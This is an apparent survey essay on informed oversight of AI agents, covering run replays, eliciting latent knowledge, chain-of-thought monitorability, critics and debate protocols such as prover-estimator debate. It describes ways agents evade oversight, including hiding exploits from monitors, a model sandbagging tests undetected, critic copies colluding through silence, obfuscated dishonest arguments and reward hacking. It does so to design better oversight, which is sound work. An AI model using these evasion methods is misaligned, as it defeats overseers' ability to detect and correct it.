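A language model's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers used to choose each word. If the model uses tools such as a search engine, it also depends on what they return. An overseer with all of these can run a copy through the same steps and get the same action, apart from small rounding differences between computers. The copy no longer has to work backwards from the action, because it is in the position the agent was in.

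In the oracle model, the copy draws the same z as the agent and makes the same query for O(zxx) while the overseer watches, so the overseer doesn't have to search for z. A replay would also reveal the input that produces a forbidden hash, the message hidden in a cat picture, the primes used to make a time-lock puzzle and the secret key to a backdoored classifier, as long as the agent chose them during the recorded run.

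The record has to come from something the agent can't alter. If the agent keeps its own log, it could compute a forbidden hash and then write that it tossed 256 coins and happened to get this string. An honest agent that really got the string by tossing coins would write the same log. If the overseer supplies the random bits instead, and the agent has no other source of randomness, the overseer can detect the lie because the string doesn't match the bits.

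Developers usually control the random numbers and the tools during training, so they can keep such a record. Keeping one is harder when an agent works for weeks on other people's computers. If the agent randomly generated a key during an earlier task and saved it in a file, the key won't be among the current run's random numbers, so the record must also cover the file's history.

A replay also takes at least as much compute as the original run. Christiano's general answer to compute-heavy oversight is to do less of it. If the overseer takes ten times as much compute to run as the agent, developers can keep the total manageable by rating fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions.

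### What a record leaves out

Giving the overseer the agent's thought processes would let it use all the information the agent has, but as Arbital points out, the overseer must then understand something about how the agent's mind works. How much it must understand depends on the record:

| Record | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers and tool log | Keys, hidden messages and any source the agent looked up | A source the agent memorized in training |
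| Written reasoning | Plans, doubts and sources that the agent writes down | Whatever the agent leaves out |
| Internal activations | Every number the network computed during the run | What the numbers mean |

A tool log is enough to expose the plagiarized essay if the agent took the book from the library during the task. If the agent learned the book in training, the log shows no search, and the overseer again has to compare the essay with every book.

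The activations contain whatever the network used to reproduce the passage. But a network with 10 billion weights performs roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions for each word it writes, or about 20 trillion for a 1,000-word essay. A person checking one per second would need more than 600,000 years. A copy could check them much faster, but being the same network doesn't mean it can interpret them, just as having a brain doesn't enable a person to read a brain scan.

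### Regularities that nobody can explain

Suppose an agent recommends houses to buyers, and surveyors' reports on those houses determine the agent's rating. After a million reports, its weights favor houses with a certain combination of age, brickwork and position. Those houses might be sound, or they might have damp that surveyors tend to miss. A replay shows the network giving a house a high score, but the agent never wrote down a reason and may not have one in a form people could read.

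In an online discussion, Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to any action it didn't understand. The agent would then be no better than the overseer, but amplification could improve both later. Christiano replied that some actions work well because of regularities that are very hard to discover, and that these regularities may be very important to intelligent behavior. An agent that had to avoid such actions would fall behind agents that didn't. By the time amplification had enabled the overseer to understand one of these actions, there would be more sophisticated ones that it still couldn't understand.

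Dai suggested that the agent could explain its reasons. Christiano objected that the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and that an agent can know things through complicated regularities in its training data that no hint would reveal. The overseer could instead approve an action because similar ones had gone well before, as people often do, but the agent may know that those earlier actions only looked good. In the example, houses with undetected damp would have excellent survey records.

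Dai then guessed that the problem was memory. The agent has learned from all its past training, whereas the overseer starts afresh with each action, so perhaps the overseer should have the training data as well. Christiano agreed that this was a reason not to consider the problem hopeless. But the overseer might not learn as much from the data as the agent did. An overseer with the million survey reports and the owners' later repair bills could discover that the favored houses need more repairs, but only if it thought to make that comparison or could find patterns as well as the agent's training does.

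Dai's rule of refusing what the overseer doesn't understand still appeals to developers who can accept a weaker agent. But Christiano doubted that anyone could state it clearly, because every action has some consequences that people understand and many that they don't.

The overseer doesn't have to understand the agent completely. In a related exchange, Christiano said it only needs to know the facts the agent knows. His example was linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits a set of data. Running the procedure is far easier than designing a good model by hand, but the resulting model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

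### A definition of being better informed

Christiano tried to make this standard precise in *Towards formalizing universality*. He takes the overseer's beliefs to be the answers it gives to questions. This wouldn't work for the agent, which may answer dishonestly or be unable to answer, so he considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For instance, someone could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. A method is reasonable if it doesn't work out the answers itself. It shouldn't credit a program that answers "yes" to everything with knowing that a difficult theorem is true, even though the program gives the right answer.

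Requiring the overseer to be more accurate than the agent about everything would be too strict, because learning a true fact can move some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore compares the two from the viewpoint of an observer, such as a developer. Write E for the observer's expectations, E_O for the overseer's and E_A for those ascribed to the agent. The overseer epistemically dominates the agent if

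E[X | Φ(E_O, E_A)] = E[E_O[X] | Φ(E_O, E_A)]

for every bounded quantity X and every piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs (with a technical condition on Φ that helps to avoid paradoxes of self-reference). In plain words, an observer who learned what both of them believe would still go by the overseer's estimate, because the agent's beliefs would add nothing to it.

In the bridge example, let X be 1 if the bridge is safe and 0 if it isn't. The overseer's estimate is 0.7, but the agent has inspected the bridge and knows it is unsafe. An observer who learns both estimates, and knows about the inspection, will expect X to be about 0. The right-hand side of the equation is 0.7, so the overseer doesn't dominate the agent. If the agent shares what it found, the overseer's estimate falls to 0 and the two sides are equal.

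A method of building overseers is ascription universal if, for every computation, it produces an overseer that dominates that computation. If such an overseer rates actions by their expected true value, the observer should expect a higher-rated action to be better than a lower-rated one, whatever the agent believes. This would give developers a reason to trust the ratings without assuming that anyone reasons perfectly.

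Awkwardly, the definition requires the overseer to know every fact the observer knows, including a number the observer has just thought of. Christiano sees the dependence on an observer as a by-product of his approach and hopes for a definition without it.

Christiano distinguishes an idealized version, in which the overseer searches perfectly, from a practical one, in which its search is limited. The idealized overseer might be a debate between flawless debaters in front of a human judge, with a length that depends only on how complex the agent's computation is. A flawless debater could find the z in the oracle model unaided, so hidden keys are no obstacle in this version. The practical overseer also receives the agent's computation as a hint, for example as a transcript of the run. Christiano doesn't expect a practical version to succeed unless the corresponding idealized one would.

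One of his examples shows why even a complete transcript may not be enough. Suppose training selects a program that answers questions about a room by simulating every atom in it, and Bob is in the room. The positions of the atoms determine whether Bob has a key in his pocket, so the program can reasonably be said to contain this information. The overseer can look up the position of any atom, but nothing in the program refers to Bob or to keys. To find out whether Bob has the key, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis, a rule that connects arrangements of atoms with people and objects.

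Christiano suggests the overseer could search for such rules and keep those that explain the most. A correct rule for locating Bob should account for many other facts about the room, such as what a camera there records. He hopes finding the rule is not much harder than finding the simulation, because the simulation must already encode part of the connection in order to explain what people observe. He describes this thinking as early and very informal.

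He also imagines a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to mathematical constraints and reading its forecast from one cell. The overseer can easily tell from the program's record that its forecasts are good. But the other cells may contain accurate information about other matters, and the overseer can't use it until it works out what each row stands for. A row that tracked whether investors would notice a fraud would look like any other row of numbers.

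### Getting the agent to report what it knows

Christiano and his research organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), later worked on this difficulty under the name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ARC describes the goal as training models to answer "straightforward" questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model has encoded is to ask it in some form, but no method is guaranteed to recover what it knows.

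Suppose a network correctly predicts which walls are damp as part of planning how to sell houses. Developers add a reporter, a second output that reads the network's activations and answers the question "Is this wall damp?" They train it to match surveyors' conclusions about 10,000 walls. The reporter could learn either to give the network's own prediction or to predict what the surveyor will conclude. Both methods give the same answer whenever the surveyor is right. If the surveyors are wrong about 100 of the walls, the first method matches 99% of their conclusions and the second matches 100%, so training favors the reporter that repeats the surveyors' mistakes.

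The agent paints over a damp wall, and the overseer asks the reporter about it. A reporter that predicts what surveyors would say will answer that the wall is dry, even though the activations it reads encode that the wall is damp. Christiano acknowledged this gap in his exchange with Alfour.

Using only walls that the surveyors got right would remove the advantage of copying their mistakes, but it wouldn't make the reporter truthful. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that a model then has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is true. Its example is a language model that works out what its questioner is most likely to believe. The model answers yes when asked whether it is completely honest, and it blames all problems on the questioner's outgroup when asked for a superintelligent insight.

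Training might still favor a truthful reporter because it is simpler. The planner has already worked out whether the wall is damp, while a reporter that predicts what surveyors would say also needs a model of surveyors. But an agent that seeks high ratings from surveyors probably already contains such a model.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for proposed ELK algorithms. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 across 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. It later turned to a mathematical problem it considered central to ELK, which was how to reason about a complicated computation by presuming its parts are independent unless there is reason to think otherwise.

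### Explaining the network instead of questioning it

ARC now wants to use an explanation of how a network works to estimate what it will do. An overview that ARC published, written by one researcher as a personal view, describes the plan. Researchers would record each new structure as it appears in the weights during training. They would use these records to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model to lower that estimate.

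The estimate must not assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. This could help with rare exploits. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An estimate based on the learned algorithm might reveal the misbehavior without any examples of it.

The overview recommends watching training instead of just inspecting the finished network, because someone could have obfuscated its weights. ARC hopes to record the structure as it forms, much as a replay lets the overseer see the key before the agent hides it.

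The results so far are a long way from an overseer for real agents. ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network with random weights more efficiently than testing random inputs does. Trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and ARC says in the overview that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding and using that structure. The part of the plan closest to recognizing exploits is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a survey result that is good only because of fresh paint. Nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

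Another difficulty, according to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that an explanation of limited size has to focus on what accounts for the model's performance, but a hidden scheme may contribute nothing to performance. The explanation would have to include the scheme while leaving out countless other details that don't affect performance, and the post offers no way to do this. A researcher who had returned to ARC commented that its answers to most of these questions were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but wasn't sure that they would be more comforting.

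In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, describes the work as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, which he gives a 20–30% chance. He says even people who are optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to fail at some point, when humans relying on advice they can't trust are unable to recognize malicious behavior even after someone points it out. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than a 50% chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Since he has just chosen to lead the project, these estimates are unlikely to be too pessimistic.

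### Reading what the agent writes

Activations are hard to interpret, but many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act. An overseer can read this text, known as a chain of thought, without any theory of how the network works. If an agent can't plan a complicated exploit without writing some of it down, the overseer can read that part of the plan. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, coauthored a 2025 paper that called reading the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

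Recent evidence supports the word "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability substantial, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

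These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that it can, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that it may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The long plan that an elaborate exploit requires might therefore still be visible.

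OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging if the flags reflect what the models did. But if they depend partly on what the models wrote in their reasoning, a model that writes less about its misbehavior would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

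Using an agent's written reasoning for informed oversight can also make that reasoning less informative. If the overseer lowers a rating whenever the reasoning mentions an exploit, training favors an agent that uses the exploit without mentioning it. Developers can avoid this by showing the reasoning only to a separate monitor that has no effect on the ratings, but then the reasoning no longer helps the overseer rate the action. A tool log is less vulnerable to this pressure because somebody else keeps it, so the agent can't leave a query out.

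Changes in how developers build models could also leave less reasoning for an overseer to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more of their reasoning before they write a word. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

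OpenAI says its results make it important to develop ways of auditing models beyond reading their reasoning. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* (2026), a critical commentary, argues that the company has no promising backup yet, although it is investing in several other methods. The commentary expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor, and thinks it very likely that within a year this monitoring will no longer do the job OpenAI now relies on it for.

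## Using copies as critics and debaters

Even if nobody can read an agent's reasoning, another copy can examine its actions. Developers can reward that copy for each flaw it reports, so that the overseer only has to confirm flaws instead of finding them. This works if the copy can find the flaw, gets more reward for reporting it than for keeping quiet, and can demonstrate it in steps the overseer can follow.

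### Paying the agent to confess

Christiano considered a simpler scheme in his March 2016 essay, in which the agent reports on itself. It submits an explanation along with its action, and training rewards it for maximizing

B + λ · Info

Here B is the overseer's rating, Info measures how much the overseer learns about the action from the explanation, and λ sets how much the overseer rewards that information. However, an explanation that reveals a flaw also lowers B.

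Suppose a house seller with a damp wall has three options, with these invented scores:

| | B | Info | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the wall | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Paint over it and say nothing | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Paint over it and say so | 20 | 10 | 30 | 120 |

The seller hides the bad news when λ is below 6, and above 6 he paints over the damp so that he has something to confess. No value of λ makes him repair the wall. The same problem arises with any exploit that earns more than honest work while it stays hidden, because the overseer has to reward the agent for disclosing it with at least what it would earn in secret, which is already more than honest work earns.

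Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* proposes a fix in which the overseer rates each action before reading its explanation, using what it learned from earlier explanations, and rewards an explanation only for new information. The first time a seller paints over damp and admits it, he is paid for both the wall and the admission. After that, the surveyor tests fresh paint for damp, so the painted wall earns 20, the admission earns nothing, and repairing the wall is the best option. Each action is a separate training episode, so the agent has no reason to behave badly now to earn more later.

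The repair requires explanations that help with later cases. The seller's confession helps because the surveyor can now look for damp under any fresh paint. In Christiano's oracle model, an agent that reveals its random string exposes only that one action, because it will choose a different string next time. The overseer could look for signs of the trick in a trace of the agent's computation, as Saunders suggests, but then detection would depend mostly on the trace.

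Saunders also acknowledged that an agent may learn to carry out a deceptive strategy before it learns to explain it well. Until it can explain the strategy, nobody can tell that anything is wrong. Training the agent to explain itself becomes harder when each kind of explanation earns a reward only once.

### A critic with opposing interests

The scheme fails because the agent rewarded for disclosing flaws also chooses how many flaws there are. Using a separate critic avoids this. The agent's reward is the rating after the critique, and the critic's reward is the amount by which its confirmed criticism lowered the rating. The critic can't create flaws in order to report them, and the agent gets no reward for information, so it has no incentive to choose actions with a lot to disclose.

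The critic doesn't have to be very reliable. If it finds the damp with probability p, painting over the wall earns the seller 80 − 60p points on average, which is less than the 70 points for a repair when p exceeds one in six. But if the hidden flaw depends on a random 160-bit string, p is practically zero and cheating still earns more than a repair. A record of the agent's random numbers could raise p to nearly one, so developers may need both the record and the critic.

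Rewarding a critic for finding flaws also encourages it to invent them. A critic that reports damp in every house does well if the surveyor believes it. The overseer can penalize false complaints, but only if it can identify them. This is easy for damp, which can be checked with a moisture meter, and much harder for a complaint about a long chain of reasoning.

### Whether a copy will report another copy

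A copy that shares the agent's aims might keep quiet when it plays the critic. Rewarding the critic for reporting flaws is supposed to prevent this. Even if the critic at first reports only one in a hundred of the flaws it sees, those reports earn points and silence earns nothing, so training makes reports more common, just as it makes successful exploits more common. Sharing weights doesn't prevent this, because the model can tell which role it is playing and can learn to behave differently in each.

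The argument assumes that the critic sometimes reports a flaw and that it tries to maximize its own score. If it never reports a flaw, training has no reports to reinforce. A model with long-term aims might deliberately stay silent and expect its copies to do the same. If the debate is zero-sum, exposing a flaw also doesn't change the combined score of both copies, so a model that tried to maximize that total would have no reason to prefer exposing a flaw to hiding it.

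The overseer could plant flaws and see whether the critic reports them. This would catch a critic that never reports anything, but not one that can recognize planted flaws and reports only those. A critic from a different company might have less reason to protect the agent, but it might also know less about what the agent can do.

### Debate between two copies

The agent may have a good answer to a criticism, and the overseer may not be able to tell who is right. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting the two sides argue. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements, and then a human judge decides who won. Each agent tries to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

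Debate can make a huge argument manageable because the judge only has to check the part in dispute. Suppose a program runs for a million steps and one of them is wrong. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds the judge has a single step to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more realistic example, an imagined dispute about a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value, and the argument narrows to which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

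A judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano extended this to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long, by adding cross-examination. Each time a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so a debater that used a vague word can't put off choosing its meaning until it sees which one helps. This makes a copy useful even if it would rather not report anything, because its answers can contradict the debater's.

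Irving and his coauthors also ran a small experiment in which two debating agents helped a classifier identify handwritten digits when it could see only a few pixels. Jan Leike and colleagues called the results promising in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), but they asked whether lying would still be harder when statements are not easy to check, and whether people could judge debaters better than themselves at persuasion and deception.

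Theorists still often assume that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of queries in a debate needs to grow only logarithmically, but it lists as open questions whether this holds for debaters with limited computing power and for real language models.

### One false step that neither copy can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported tests of debate in which people argued about physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem.

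Suppose N is the product of two 300-digit primes that neither debater knows. One copy, D, dishonestly argues that N is prime, and another, H, argues that it isn't. Both can run a fast test that shows N is not prime without revealing its factors, so both know that D is wrong.

D points out that if N is not prime, it must have a factor no larger than its square root. D then divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, because one range contains the smaller prime. H must choose a range to dispute but can only guess, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. D then divides the chosen range into another 1,000, and so on. It takes about a hundred rounds to reach a number that the judge can check, and H's chance of guessing correctly every time is about 1 in 10^300. Once H guesses wrong, everything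 D says about the disputed range is true.

Being as capable as D doesn't help H, because H has to factor N, which neither of them can do, while D only has to divide up a range of numbers. Unlike the twin who chose the primes herself, D doesn't know where the false claim is, so it has no private fact to disclose, and replaying its run would reveal nothing useful.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to work on a judge, because H could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. The judge would then know that H's failure to find a mistake in D's argument means very little. But they also gave a more general recipe, in which a debater defending a false claim F chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and the debater doesn't need to know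 which. The debater can then split each claim in two in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false.

A judge who distrusts all long, complicated arguments can end up rejecting honest ones. One honest argument about physics had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If exactly one of 1,000 claims is false and the judge checks ten at random, there is a 99% chance that all ten are true.

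One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may be hard to justify. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to prove it to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with that power. The argument has to be short enough to check thoroughly, or robust enough to hold unless many steps are wrong. A commenter on their post extended the problem to iterated amplification. A team might split a question into subquestions that the copies can't answer, and nobody could always tell the resulting mistake from a correct answer without going through the whole tree of subquestions.

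Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dealt with short arguments in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024). Under their rules, an honest debater can always win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument in this form can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short.

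### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, defends an answer, and an estimator, Bob, only says how likely each part of her argument is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
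2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these imply about the claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. If the two differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses and Bob gains.
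5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. At the end, the human judge decides the last subclaim, and the protocol compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

The stakes grow each round, so an honest Alice who eventually exposes one of Bob's errors wins back more than she lost earlier. She also receives a small reward at the start, based on how closely her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

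Suppose Alice claims that N is prime because none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. Bob can answer that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be that one, so he gives each range a 99.9% chance of having no factor. This is consistent with his earlier estimate that N is certainly not prime, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two. She can then pick a range and say that 99.9% is too low. She will almost always be right and gain 0.001, but one time in a thousand she will lose 0.999, so she gains nothing on average unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

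The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers both an honest and a dishonest Alice. Let d be the depth of the debate and ρ a number that measures how sensitive her argument is to errors. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable enough, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points whatever Bob does. And for any strategy she might use, there is a Bob who keeps her average score down to

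(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. An Alice who always lies therefore earns almost nothing, even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaws in them. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium will produce an Alice who is almost always correct.

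Two things limit the theorem's practical use. The amount of computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so the 1,000 ranges above illustrate the idea but would be far too many in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove only that a suitable Bob exists. Their construction uses the correct answers, which nobody has, so developers would have to hope that training finds such a Bob without them.

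Bob also has to know what Alice knows. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a plainer account of the protocol. A reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is but Bob doesn't. Irving replied with a version of the symmetry argument, saying that he and Brown-Cohen assume Alice and Bob are the same model or similar ones. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar model that can see her thoughts or her context, but that this wouldn't hold if she were a stronger or very different model. The protocol can handle flaws that neither copy can find, but it still needs something like a record of Alice's run to handle facts that only she knows.

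### What the stability condition excludes

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't change the conclusion too often. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its correct answer, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. The smallest ρ for which this is true depends on the argument:

| Argument | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do | 4 |
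| Most papers support a claim, and 50 out of 99 do | 50 |
| A proof is correct, and all 100 of its steps have to be | 100 |

With two-thirds of the studies in favor, at least a sixth of all the studies would have to change sides to overturn the majority. If that sixth is picked at random from the studies in favor, each of those has a 1 in 4 chance of being picked. A probability of ε = 1/4 is therefore enough to change the conclusion every time, so ρ = 4. In the proof, changing one random step is enough, and each step has only a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen.

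The protocol needs the condition because Bob can be dishonest too. If Alice gives a correct proof with 100 steps, Bob can claim that the proof is certainly wrong but that each step has only a 1% chance of containing an error. Alice knows that every step is right, but she can win only a small amount on whichever step she picks. Bob gave the same kind of answer when he honestly didn't know which range contained a factor. The protocol can't distinguish these cases, so it rejects both arguments to be safe.

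The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem false. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it shouldn't much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as telling honest obfuscated arguments from dishonest ones, and the new protocol doesn't do that for her original examples. The researcher Jacob Pfau suggested that the result should significantly change the views of anyone who hadn't realized that a liar could be made to lose. Both points seem right. It is valuable to know that an agent can't gain from an argument too tangled for anyone to check, but an overseer that rejects all such arguments will also reject some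 good work.

This limitation is a particular problem for recognizing exploits. If Alice defends a program by claiming that each of its 1,000 functions is sound, a flaw in any one makes her conclusion false, so ρ is 1,000. She may be able to find a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that one exists whenever the basic claims have enough independent evidence, but they left open how often people can find such evidence in practice. For a program, the evidence might come from many different tests, but tests written by copies of one model could miss the same flaws.

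*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of papers support a claim when fewer than half do. She must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by choosing a paper at random from her list, even if he doesn't know where the lies are.

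If ρ is 4 and there are ten levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. A few million debates might be enough to catch Alice. With 99 subclaims at each level, checking the whole tree would take about 9 × 10^19 steps. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question, not only on average.

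Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgments as a black box, with access to people's answers but no assumptions about how those answers fit together. Finding a flaw then takes about ρ^d queries, where d is the number of levels. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims at each level, and debate takes about as many queries as checking everything. So the need for stability isn't specific to the 2025 protocol, and any general improvement would have to use some structure in human judgments.

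Human judgments can also be wrong in predictable ways. One reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Irving accepted that systematic biases could break the scheme before the debate protocol mattered. He was especially worried about automated safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes might work.

### Tests with language models

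According to Li and colleagues, several experiments provide some evidence that debate helps weak language models judge stronger ones. Li and colleagues also mention large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Neither the experiments nor the training shows that debate can cope with obfuscated arguments. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too underpowered in various ways to detect this problem.

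In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover and the estimator both started as the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, for up to 100 batches.

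Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although training the largest took four days. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about 50%.

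Guan and Hou describe this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, not just a matter of scale, but their results don't establish that. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts isn't playing the game the theorem describes, and much more capable models were available in 2026. The experiment shows that setting up the right rewards isn't enough to make small models learn the intended strategies. They used only shallow debates and didn't build a test with hidden flaws, so the experiment leaves open whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

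Barnes would like experiments with well-trained human judges who engage closely with the arguments. She thinks these experiments should test whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, not merely whether it beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau suggested a test in which two debaters can see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge can't, and the debaters argue about whether the proof relies on some other theorem. The dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater can't win by finding a mathematical error and has to explain why a textbook would be more likely to use the real proof.

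## How well models judge work they could have produced

Most experiments on copies as overseers use a simpler setup than debate. One model writes an answer, and another run of the same model, or a similar model, judges whether the answer is right. Nobody tells the judge where to look, so these experiments mainly test whether it can find a flaw.

### Measuring the gap

The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model produces correct answers and how well it judges answers. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure it by how much a judge improves a set of answers by filtering them. For a generator f and a judge g,

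gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

J(f) is the average true value of f's answers. When answers are either right or wrong, this is the share that are right. The first term is the same average over only the answers that g accepts. If f and g are the same model, the gap is what the model gains by checking its own work.

Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and c its catch rate, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

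J(f filtered by g) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If a generator is right 40% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, two-thirds of the accepted answers are correct. That is a gap of about 27 percentage points over the generator's own accuracy. The gap is zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

A judge's catch rate is an average over the errors the generator makes, and training leaves mostly the errors the judge misses. Suppose 99% of wrong answers contain slips that the judge catches 90% of the time, and the other 1% contain a flaw it never catches. The judge initially catches 89% of wrong answers. If each round of training removes the errors it caught, that rate falls to 45% after two rounds and below 1% after four.

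Some direct evidence suggests that the pattern of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports training models against real monitors and against simulated ones. To simulate a monitor, the researchers took the correct verdicts on whether the model had cheated and flipped some at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed reward hacking at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

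A model can't learn which hacks will get past a monitor whose mistakes are random. If the monitor is right 70% of the time, every hack has a 30% chance of passing and every correct solution has a 70% chance. If both get the same reward when they pass and everything else gets none, honest work brings more reward on average for any model that can solve more than about 43% of its tasks. A real monitor with the same average accuracy may miss one kind of hack every time, and a model that discovers this kind gets more reward by always using it.

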